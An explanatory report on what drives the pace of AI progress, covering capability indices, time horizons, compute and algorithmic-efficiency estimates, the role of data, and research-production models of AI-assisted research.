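# What drives the pace of AI progress, and how forecasts split its sources

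## What is being forecast and how its causes are split

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how soon computers will be able to do particular kinds of work, from translating a page to running a research project. Researchers have published them since about 1950, and companies, investors and governments now plan around them. Each forecast depends on a view of what makes AI improve. Some forecasters extrapolate the growth in computing power, some wait for a new idea, and others ask how long investors will keep paying. Forecasters who divide the causes differently also collect different evidence.

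Capability progress, the quantity being forecast, is growth in what AI systems can do. Adoption and profit are separate and can lag well behind it. Researchers measure capability progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, or by the length of the tasks a system can complete.

### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a short time. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, and models released years apart often have no benchmark in common. To address this, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

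The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assign each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that point should score about 73%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. An optimisation program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores on record, which in the 2025 paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not share a benchmark, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they do have. The calculation uses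 neither release dates nor computing power, so a rising trend in the results does not come from the assumptions.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but beat Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164, so the overall ranking does not hold in one of the fields that matter most commercially. The two-point overall gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

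A high score on the index also does not ensure that a model can do useful work. The top models have changed again since Astra's release, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two new leaders and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

The other common measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, introduced the measure in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 170 software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to features that take days. On these tasks, the 50% horizon rose from a few seconds in 2019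 to about 2.5 hours in 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 20 to 30 minutes, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the length of job one can safely hand over. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR gives no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

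The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon and found that it explained 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would mean a doubling about every four months if the old conversion still held. The same progress is a straight line on one scale and an exponential on the other, so a forecaster who calls it "steady" or "explosive" may only be reporting the choice of scale. A change in the trend is more informative because it shows up on both. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October of that year.

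A driver is something that would change the pace of progress if it changed. The ECI and the time horizon move together, but neither drives the other.

### Sorting the causes by where they come from

One way to sort the drivers of AI progress is by who produces them. Some progress comes from the algorithms, training methods and curated data that AI researchers produce themselves. A recent example is reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, while the best models without this training have gained only 6.

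Other progress is a spillover, an advance made in another field for its own purposes and then used in AI. The standard example is the computer chip. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that computation per dollar has grown by about 1.5x a year over six decades. For most of that time, buyers wanted faster machines for offices, laboratories and games, and AI researchers benefited without paying for the development.

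The remaining source is social acceptance, meaning the willingness of funders, customers, governments and the public to pay for AI, permit it and use it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Discoveries in computer science can't produce such a budget by themselves. Investors and customers also had to decide that the product was worth the money, and governments had to let the company build and sell it.

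### Sorting them by input

Most current forecasts use a different division, into compute, algorithms and data. Bengio and colleagues set it out in this form.

Compute covers the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers use to build and run AI systems. More compute lets developers train larger models and use larger datasets. It can also improve a finished model's answers by letting the model run longer on each one.

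Algorithmic advances let developers get more performance from a given amount of compute, and sometimes make new abilities possible. GPT-5, for instance, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

Data means the material that models learn from: internet text, images, and synthetic data, which other models generate. Both the amount and the quality matter.

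Bengio and colleagues put annual growth at about 5x for the training compute of the largest models, 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency, and 2.5x for the size of training datasets. These figures overlap. A larger dataset takes more compute to process, so part of the growth in data is already counted in the growth in compute.

Dividing progress by input is convenient because each input has a unit, or something close to one, but it leaves open who supplies the input and why. *How do we factorize the key drivers of AI progress*, an undated outline on the forecasting site Metaculus, illustrates this. Its main branches are compute, algorithms and data. Moore's law, the long-run trend towards more computing power on a chip, appears under compute, along with export restrictions and military demand. Neuroscience appears under algorithms, as does immigration policy, which affects how many researchers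 a country has. Regulation appears under all three branches, so social acceptance has no branch of its own even though it can affect each of them.

A rough translation between the two splits is still possible:

| Quantity in a forecast | Place in the split by input | Source on which it mostly depends | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computation | Compute | Social acceptance | Better models attract more money |
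| Computation per dollar | Compute | Neighbouring fields | AI demand now pays for chip design |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms | Work inside the field | Some ideas come from other sciences |
| Training data | Data | Mixed | Web text is a spillover, curated and synthetic data are not |

The row for computation per dollar, which forecasters call price-performance, has become the least secure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 1.49x a year since 2023, almost exactly the long-run rate for computing in general. But it barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips sold largely for AI. Google's TPUs are designed for AI, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. When chip designers work to AI companies' orders, their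 advances are no longer spillovers from work done for another purpose. The 1.49x combines these advances with gains from finer manufacturing, which began as a spillover and still contributes. It would therefore be a mistake to credit all of the growth to neighbouring fields, or to assume that it would continue at the same rate if AI companies stopped buying.

Data poses the opposite problem, because most of the original material came from outside the field, even though data sounds like something the field produces. Millions of people put that text on the web for their own reasons, and developers cannot order another stock of it. Researchers do produce some data by having models propose solutions to mathematical problems, checking them automatically and training on the correct ones. Bengio and colleagues put the public stock of high-quality text at about 10¹³ tokens (a token is a word or a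 piece of one) and note that the largest training sets are already approaching that size.

Finally, spending affects AI capability but is also affected by it, since spending depends on acceptance, which depends in turn on results. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue, which would slow growth in training compute.

### Multiplying the inputs

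Forecasters often combine this growth into one number, effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same ECI score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled.

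Training compute itself is money times what the money buys, so the full identity is

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first term, spending, can be defined in two ways. If it means the purchase price of the chips, a dollar buys a speed, in operations per second, so the length of the training run must be a separate factor. A cluster performs twice as many operations in 180 days as in 90. If spending means the cost of the chip time used, run length is already included. Data has no term of its own. The amount of data is counted in training compute, and its quality mostly in algorithmic efficiency, because Ho and colleagues, like others who estimate efficiency, treat algorithms and data together as one training recipe.

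*Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by 5x a year and price-performance by 1.49x. Dividing the first by the second leaves about 3.4x a year for spending and run length together, which roughly matches Epoch AI's finding that training costs are rising by 3.5x a year. If, for example, algorithmic efficiency grows by 3x a year, effective compute grows by 5 × 3 = 15x a year.

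| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and run length | 3.36x | 1.75 | 45% |
| Price-performance | 1.49x | 0.58 | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency (assumed) | 3x | 1.58 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15x | 3.91 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The shares are calculated from the column of doublings, which are logarithms. Percentage increases would not work because they don't add up to the total. The three factors rise by 236%, 49% and 200%, which sums to 485%, while effective compute rises by 1,400%. The other 915 points come from the factors multiplying one another, and there is no fair way to divide them among the factors. Logarithms leave no such remainder because they turn the product into a sum, log(a × b) = log a + log b. They also give the same shares over any period if growth is constant. After two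 years, effective compute has grown 225x and algorithms have contributed a factor of 9, which is still 41% of the doublings.

There is a more substantive reason too. Within a family of models that share a recipe, Ho and colleagues model capability as rising by a fixed amount with each doubling of training compute:

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain per unit of log compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. As long as k is constant, a doubling adds the same amount of capability whichever factor supplies it, so a factor's share of the doublings is also its share of the capability gained. Ho and colleagues point out that better algorithms might also change k. The efficiency gain would then depend on the size of the model, and the factors could no longer be cleanly separated.

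The 41% share for algorithms depends heavily on their assumed growth rate, and would be 30% or 53% at either end of the 2x to 6x range. The other rates are firmer, but they describe different periods. The 5x for training compute covers the period since 2020, while the 1.49x covers the period since 2023 and is in constant 2025 dollars. Estimates near 3x for algorithms rest on older models. Genewein and colleagues multiply rates for roughly the past decade, 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms, and get 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x. In logarithms, their figures give investment 38%, hardware 17% and algorithms 45%. Algorithms move from second place to first at the same assumed rate, only because the growth in spending comes from a different period.

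Combining growth rates from different periods can also suggest growth that cannot last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5x a year since 2024, while training compute has grown by 5x a year since 2020. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run would roughly double every year. Developers can keep increasing that share for a while because it starts small, but not indefinitely.

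### Causes, accounts and predictions

A table of shares shows how much each factor grew over a given period relative to the whole. A 41% share for algorithms doesn't mean that algorithms cause 41% of AI progress, because causation depends on what would happen if one factor changed and everything else were free to respond.

A factor's share of past growth can differ from the effect of removing it, most plainly when the factor stays constant. Legal permission to train large models has a share of zero because it did not grow, but progress at the frontier would largely stop if governments withdrew it. Factors can also affect each other. AI companies spend most of their compute on research and development, as Bengio and colleagues report, and researchers use it to try out new algorithms. A cut in funding would presumably slow the discovery of algorithms as well as shrink training runs, yet those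 discoveries would still be listed in the table under algorithms alone.

Training compute grew and algorithms improved over the same years, and Ho and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to tell which of them produced a given gain. To separate the two, they estimated k by comparing models within each of three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), where the training recipe stayed the same and the compute varied. With four models per family, their estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

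Prediction, by contrast, doesn't require knowing the causes. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of the best models at each date and extended it by three years. Converted to a time horizon, the line reaches 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The calculation leaves out compute, algorithms and money, which is fine as long as they keep growing as before. Ho and colleagues also tested the method as of September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and its forecast for the following year was somewhat too low. A forecast that listed every driver might have done no better, because its author would have had to know that a new training method was about to arrive and how much it would add. A growth rate for algorithms estimated from earlier models would not have revealed either.

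## Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest to measure of the factors that multiply into effective compute. Unlike chips or training runs, it has no price or budget to look up, so researchers can only infer it from how much compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Their estimates range from under 2x to 60x a year, largely because they use the same term for different things.

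The usual measure of an innovation in algorithms or data is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If training a language model to a certain score takes 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method and 3 × 10²⁰ with the new one, the gain is 3. A developer can use the new method to reach the same score with less compute, or use the full 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the score that the old method would have reached with 27 × 10²⁰. The second option assumes that the gain is still 3 at the larger scale, which isn't always true. Similarly, adding another innovation with a gain of 2 gives a total gain of 6 only if the two don't interfere with each other, and sometimes they do.

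"Innovation" here includes better data and training techniques, as in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, though most of the literature calls the whole category "algorithmic progress".

### Retraining models and fitting trends

Researchers can measure a gain directly by training the old and new versions of a model and counting the operations each one uses. The most controlled way to do this is an ablation, in which they remove one component from a model, or replace it with its predecessor, and change nothing else. If the altered model needs 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same score, the component has a gain of 1.4. Ablations isolate the effect of one component, but every run costs money, so the models are usually small.

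In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained whole systems rather than removing parts. They started with AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Given five guesses per picture, their copy named the right object 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained later networks until each one matched that figure. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as many operations per pass. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7x a year. Moore's law delivered an 11x improvement over the same seven years.

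The 44x figure depends on seemingly minor details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer networks' learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model. That change alone often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x.

Nobody can afford to retrain a decade of language models at full size. The alternative is to collect published results and fit a formula to them, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered over 400 models and could use about 231 of them, those with a known size, training set, publication date and test result. The test result was the model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. Loss is a penalty that rises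 when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Their starting point was a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date. A billion parameters in a 2020 model count for more than a billion in a 2016 model, and the fit determines how much more. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

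In the actual fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14), or a little under 3x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the corresponding total for 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000x. That figure is loose, since halving every eight months would reach 22,000x in under ten years and more than 90,000x in eleven.

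The original interval also looks too narrow. The fit assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author, called this assumption "clearly false" in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill had argued that it could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if laboratories with small budgets compensate with better methods. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. A recalculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

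The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents α and β could vary, including over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in data held back from the fit, compared with 91% for the version they chose. The results are too close for the historical data to show whether the saving is constant or grows with scale. Larger runs and newer methods arrived together, so separating their effects takes experiments.

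### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000x. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It relates every token in a passage directly to the others. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

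| Change to the Transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the model) before each block instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for updating parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17x |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05x |

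No single change reached a 2x gain, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. That product, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, is 21.7x, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9x when they trained the complete modern Transformer and compared it with an LSTM. They also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. Based on the ablations, the modern version's expected advantage over it was 3.55x, but the measured advantage was 1.33x.

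They attribute the shortfall to how components fit together. An old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in models of its time, which were designed around it. Some of the shortfall may come from how they read the data, since the modern model's advantage over the retro one is 2.7x, rather than 1.33x, when measured from individual training curves. Still, anyone who combines the gains from a decade of papers that each report a 1.5x improvement will probably overestimate the total.

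Other researchers' estimates suggest gains of about 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives a generous total of 76x, which still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To find it, Gundlach and colleagues looked at how the gains change with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

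L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the avoidable part of the loss therefore takes about 1,700 times more compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times more with the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows 18-fold. Part of this growth is visible within the experiments, where the gain rises from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77x. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements seem to save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale.

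Gundlach and colleagues identified one other innovation whose benefit grows with compute, a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that both should instead grow by about 3.2 times. The older rule works acceptably near the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested but becomes more wasteful as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using the published formulas and did not train any models to test it.

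Extending everything to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the following reconstruction:

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352x | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

So two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, which averages 2.1x a year. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x. Better data, better tokenisers, many smaller untested ideas or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

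There is a serious possibility that the exponents are wrong. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, so applying the results to 2023 budgets means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter wider or narrower, and the curves still passed through the measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 3,360x gain could become anything from 485x to 35,860x. The LSTM may also be better than these results suggest, since researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The 3.7x gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which nobody has established for many of the models. Earlier accounts of the work cite a gain of over 20,000x because they extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP.

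The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. The two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried, and the gap between the designs widens within the measured range, without extrapolation.

### Gains that grow with compute

Dividing progress between compute and algorithms is simple if an innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A threefold efficiency gain can then be credited to algorithms, regardless of how compute budgets change. But if the gain grows with compute, training a larger model raises an algorithm's measured efficiency even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

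Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one recipe and differ only in compute, which grows at its historical rate of 4.1x a year. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both measurements are correct. With the LSTM baseline, algorithms account for about a quarter of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, even though the recipe never changes.

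If budgets stop growing, then under the usual accounting only the compute term stalls, and algorithms keep improving at their own rate. If the reconstruction is right, much of the algorithmic term would stall too, because it came from larger budgets getting more out of the Transformer. Likewise, without the Transformer, most of the money spent on compute since 2017 would have bought much less progress.

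Developers training at different scales also saw different rates of algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved by only about 20x between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law gives 32x over ten years, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms at that scale, contrary to the usual claim about the field.

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues had to assume that k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, is constant across training recipes. They lacked the data to test whether better recipes raise k, as the Transformer seems to have done.

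### What the current estimates measure

Among frontier models not distilled from larger ones, the part of capability that compute doesn't explain rose by 0.297 units a year. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two LLaMA families give estimates of 5x and 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x, because its lower k means that more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year, so the data are compatible with no algorithmic progress.

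*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest well-known figure, but it measures something different: how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. The method is to choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and find the first model to reach it, then list each later model that reached the score with less compute than any before it, and fit a line through them. Across the different scores, the median rate for 2023 to 2025 was 16x a year, and a weighted average gave 57x.

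The individual lines are erratic, with one score giving 2x a year and another about 30,000x. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. xAI had used more compute than it needed, so the drop doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement discovered that week.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that extravagant models such as Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1 were driving the whole result. Recalculating without those two gave an average of 44x and left the median at 16x, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are stronger. Later developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models use some of their compute after training, which a count of training compute misses. The two sides' forecasts were closer than their argument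 suggested. For the year to September 2026, MIRI's full post predicted a 20x reduction and Shah's figure implied about 13x.

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a developer who is behind can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho mentions in his essay, kept 97% of its parent's capability with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the parent. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but on its own it doesn't create a better model than the parent.

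| Source | Rate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | Image classification at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3x | Text prediction, initial training only, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Gain over LSTMs, rebuilt from known innovations, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (1–50x) | Benchmark capability at the frontier, without distilled models |
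| MIRI | 16–60x | Compute needed to match an existing model, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI essay | 10x (2–50x) | Ho's best guess for all training |

The estimates from before 2024 cover image models or pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning and produces reasoning models. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models matched conventional models trained with roughly ten times as much compute. Developers publish little about their post-training compute, so outsiders can't track its efficiency over time. Ho tries to include post-training in his 10x estimate, but he presents the number as a guess that might change from one day to the next.

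A forecaster needs the frontier rate to predict how good the best model will be, and the catch-up rate to predict how soon a small company can match today's best model. Using 60x to predict the best model would greatly overstate what a fixed budget can achieve. The evidence supports only a rough frontier rate of several times a year, and part of that may come from larger budgets.

### How much of it is data

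At 10x a year, six years of progress would cut compute needs a million-fold. GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (end of 2024) came out almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that the differences in their architecture could account for a reduction that large. Scale dependence may explain part of the reduction. To explain another part, he cites Beren Millidge's argument that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

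Forecasters estimate the contribution of algorithms by subtracting the effect of compute growth from overall progress and attributing the remainder to algorithms. That remainder therefore includes any other improvements, such as better data. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic material designed for the tasks they wanted models to perform. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated environments in which models practise. Companies would hardly pay that much if data made little difference.

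Spending shows that developers value data, but not how large the gain from it is. Patel and Han (2026) measured that gain at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one text collection would have favoured the models trained on it. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12x, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model, gave 3.7x. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

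The combined gain from better recipes and better data is again smaller than the product of their separate gains. That product is 44x, but the newest recipe on the newest data beat the oldest pair by 1.57x a year, or 15x over six years. Patel and Han consider the interaction between recipe and data minor, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at a slightly smaller scale. The overlap looks larger in the compute figures, although some of them rely on extrapolation.

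The result also doesn't carry over easily to frontier models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit more from removing low-quality text from their training data. Large models can tolerate such text and may do worse if aggressive filtering leaves too little data. Small runs also miss the benefit of recipe changes meant to keep very large runs from failing. Patel and Han regard these changes as the main achievement of model research in these years. The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the simpler web text of 2019 on questions about everyday English prose, but it might have done better than that text on a coding test.

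Some evidence also counts against a very large role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of older web datasets, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, that found most of them within a factor of 3 of one another, although its authors claimed 10x for their own new dataset. Ho adds that some estimates of algorithmic progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast rates. But he also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale dependence does.

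Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar position by sorting the improvements into types. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the Transformer, have raised efficiency by less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He separates these from improvements in data, techniques for handling long texts, tuning for particular hardware, and changes such as reasoning that do more than improve efficiency. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and most of his numbers are guesses.

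Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes splits the 600 into 6x for cheaper hardware, 5x for the learning algorithm, 2.5x for hardware-specific tuning and 8x for better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, data accounts for about 45% of the gain on a log scale. Because he chose the factors to multiply to 600, the exercise shows only that his account is possible. Retraining nanochat on GPT-2's data would show whether the 8x is right.

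Gains from hardware-specific tuning can be counted twice, once as better algorithms and once as more compute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year, which would come to 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects such figures include work that only keeps larger clusters running properly. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the speed it gets from 60% to 40% of the theoretical maximum. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who counts the extra chips at 60% has already included that gain in compute.

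The experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues find that one change of architecture dominates the gains from 2012 to 2023. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and find that data has mattered more than other changes since then. Both find modest gains from later refinements to the algorithms, at least in small models. Millidge's argument therefore holds up reasonably well for recent years at small scale, but nobody has published the same test at the scale of a frontier model.

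If it holds there as well, algorithmic efficiency depends less on discoveries than its name implies. AI researchers can write a filter that picks out useful web pages themselves, but paying doctors and programmers to write examples takes money, so part of the efficiency term rises and falls with budgets. Distillation relies on the compute used to train a larger model. Better selection also has a limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and researchers can only choose the best part of it so many times. Their experiment did not test whether synthetic data can replace what runs out.

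## Researchers, experiments and AI that helps with research

Better algorithms and better data are products of research. How research effort turns into algorithmic efficiency therefore determines what would happen if AI companies doubled their staff, ran short of chips for experiments, or handed the work to their own models. Forecasters usually model the process with a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

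Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves, and L is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles Ȧ, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter.

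The other exponent, 1 − β, describes how past progress affects the next improvement. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a fixed staff produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the same staff achieves less growth as efficiency rises. If β were negative, progress would speed up without new staff.

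If λ and β are both 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, however advanced the field is. For example, 100 researchers who raise efficiency from 1 to 3 in the first year will raise it to 5 in the second and 7 in the third.

| Year | Efficiency with 100 researchers | Growth that year | Researchers needed to triple efficiency every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3x | 100 |
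| 2 | 5 | 1.67x | 300 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4x | 900 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.29x | 2,700 |

If λ were 0.5 instead, the staff would have to grow ninefold every year to keep efficiency tripling.

More generally, growth stays steady when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, with both rates in logarithms. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. It is 1 when both triple every year, as in the last column of the table. Outsiders can therefore estimate the return from the two growth rates, which are easier for them to estimate than the two exponents.

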